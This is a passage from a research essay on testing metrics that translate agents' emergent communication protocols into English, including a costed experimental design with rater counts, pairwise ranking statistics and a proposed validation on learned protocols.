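In the first row, two sizeable effects cancel each other out, so communication seems to do almost nothing. In the last row, most of the large apparent gain from messages remains when the message is about another problem. The samples are small (40 to 100 problems per row), and the content effect in the last row could be zero. The confidence interval for the 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50.

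Useful content doesn't prove that a second agent was necessary either. On GSM8K, the smaller receiver did about as well with a message it had generated itself.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, also found that similar accuracy can hide different behaviour. Two agents answered medical questions separately, then one could revise its answer after a message from the other. When the message contained the sender's full reasoning, the receiver corrected 80 percent of its wrong answers when the sender was right, but kept only 42 percent of its right answers when the sender was wrong. With one method of sending internal states instead, it corrected 54 percent and kept 72 percent. Estimated accuracy over the whole test was about 71 percent with either kind of message. With no message, the receiver corrected 7 percent of its wrong answers by trying again.

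This shows that even success at the task doesn't establish that the receiver used the message's content, though none of it measures translation quality. The same subtraction works for translation scores. In the inter-category game of Levy and colleagues, BLEU was 9.21 for trained agents and 0.07 for untrained ones, a gain of 9.14. If fluent but mismatched translations scored 6, a number invented for illustration, then 5.93 points of that gain would come from sounding like captions and only 3.21 from translating the right message.

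### A small design in numbers

Here is a test that a small research group could afford.

| Part of the test | Number |
|---|---|
| Built-in protocols | 6 |
| Messages per protocol | 50 |
| Translators per protocol | 8 |
| Translations (6 × 50 × 8) | 2,400 |
| Adequacy ratings, with 3 raters per translation | 7,200 |
| Guessed references, with 5 writers per message | 1,500 |

Four of the eight translators are trained, and the other four are simulated, with planted errors in 15, 30, 45 and 60 percent of their translations. For each protocol, a random draw decides which simulated translators write clumsy English. Each of 24 raters rates 300 translations, which takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds per translation. A second group of 24 rates fluency.

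Three raters are probably enough. In the Indian-languages study, the lowest correlation between two annotators' ratings was 0.54. If one rater's reliability is 0.54, the formula used for several writers of guessed references gives the average of three raters a reliability of 0.78. A metric with a true correlation of 0.60 would then have a measured correlation of 0.53 with that average.

Eight translators form 28 pairs per protocol, or 168 pairs across six protocols. A metric that ranked the translators at random would order between 38 and 62 percent of the pairs correctly in about 95 out of 100 such experiments. This range is wider than it would be for 168 coin tosses because the pairs share translators. A good metric should score well above 62 percent, since BLEU orders about 75 percent of pairs correctly in ordinary translation.

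Testing a metric on single messages is harder. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that three metrics agreed with human preferences on only 56 to 58 percent of pairs of single translations from WMT25. Suppose researchers compare one pair of translations for each message. With the 50 messages of one protocol, the margin of error around 50 percent is about 14 points, so the test could not reliably distinguish a metric that is right 57 percent of the time from guessing. With all 300 messages, the margin is just under 6 points, and the test would detect such a metric about two times in three. Detecting it nine times in ten would take about 530 messages. Using every pair of translations for each message would help, but less than the number of pairs suggests, because the same translation appears in several pairs.

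For comparison, the WMT 2024 data that Dilanni and Deutsch used has 21 to 26 systems and 722 to 998 segments per language pair. The small design could rule out a metric that fails to rank translators, but it would give only a rough idea of how far to trust a score for one message.

The researchers should decide what counts as a pass before they see the results. They might require a metric to beat the candidate-only sentinel on single messages, score the right translation above a mismatched one clearly more than half the time, and score the generic caption below every translator that raters prefer to it.

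### Would the result hold for learned protocols?

The main objection is that a metric that works on built-in protocols may fail on learned ones. People design built-in protocols and tend to choose meanings that are easy to state in English, but a protocol learned through training may have no tidy rules.

Boldt and Mortensen (2025) faced a similar problem in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, with an algorithm that finds the smallest meaningful parts of agents' messages. They validated it on generated data with known answers, then on human language, before analysing learned protocols. A metric could be tested in the same stages. The human-language stage could use a language that the raters know but the metric wasn't trained on, and the metric could score translations using the same kinds of caption and guessed reference that it would use for a protocol.

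Boldt and Mortensen also measured how often learned protocols have several forms for one meaning, or several meanings for one form. Designers could copy those rates, along with how often agents reuse messages and symbols. This would make built-in protocols more realistic, but only in the ways researchers have measured.

Testing on varied protocols gives some protection against choosing a metric that fails on a learned code. Researchers could choose the best metric on five protocols and check whether it is still the best on the sixth, repeating this with each protocol left out in turn. If the best metric kept changing, they would have little reason to expect any of them to do well on a learned code. A metric that stayed the best across protocols designed to be as different as possible would be a much better candidate.

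The last check has to use learned protocols themselves. Suppose a metric scores one translation of a message above another. Researchers can run the sender on new photographs, ask raters which photographs each translation fits, and compare their answers with the photographs for which the sender used that message. If the higher-scoring translations usually predict the sender's behaviour better, that supports the metric without anyone having to guess the meaning. Further evidence could come from playing the game with translated messages, translating them back, or using a model listener to predict the sender's situation.

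Researchers would learn more from a metric's failure on built-in protocols than from its success. A metric that can't recognise a wrong translation of a clean, rule-based code is unlikely to do better on a messy one. Success would show only that the metric works on the kinds of meaning people thought to include, but a learned code may depend on patterns in the pixels that nobody would notice or have a word for.
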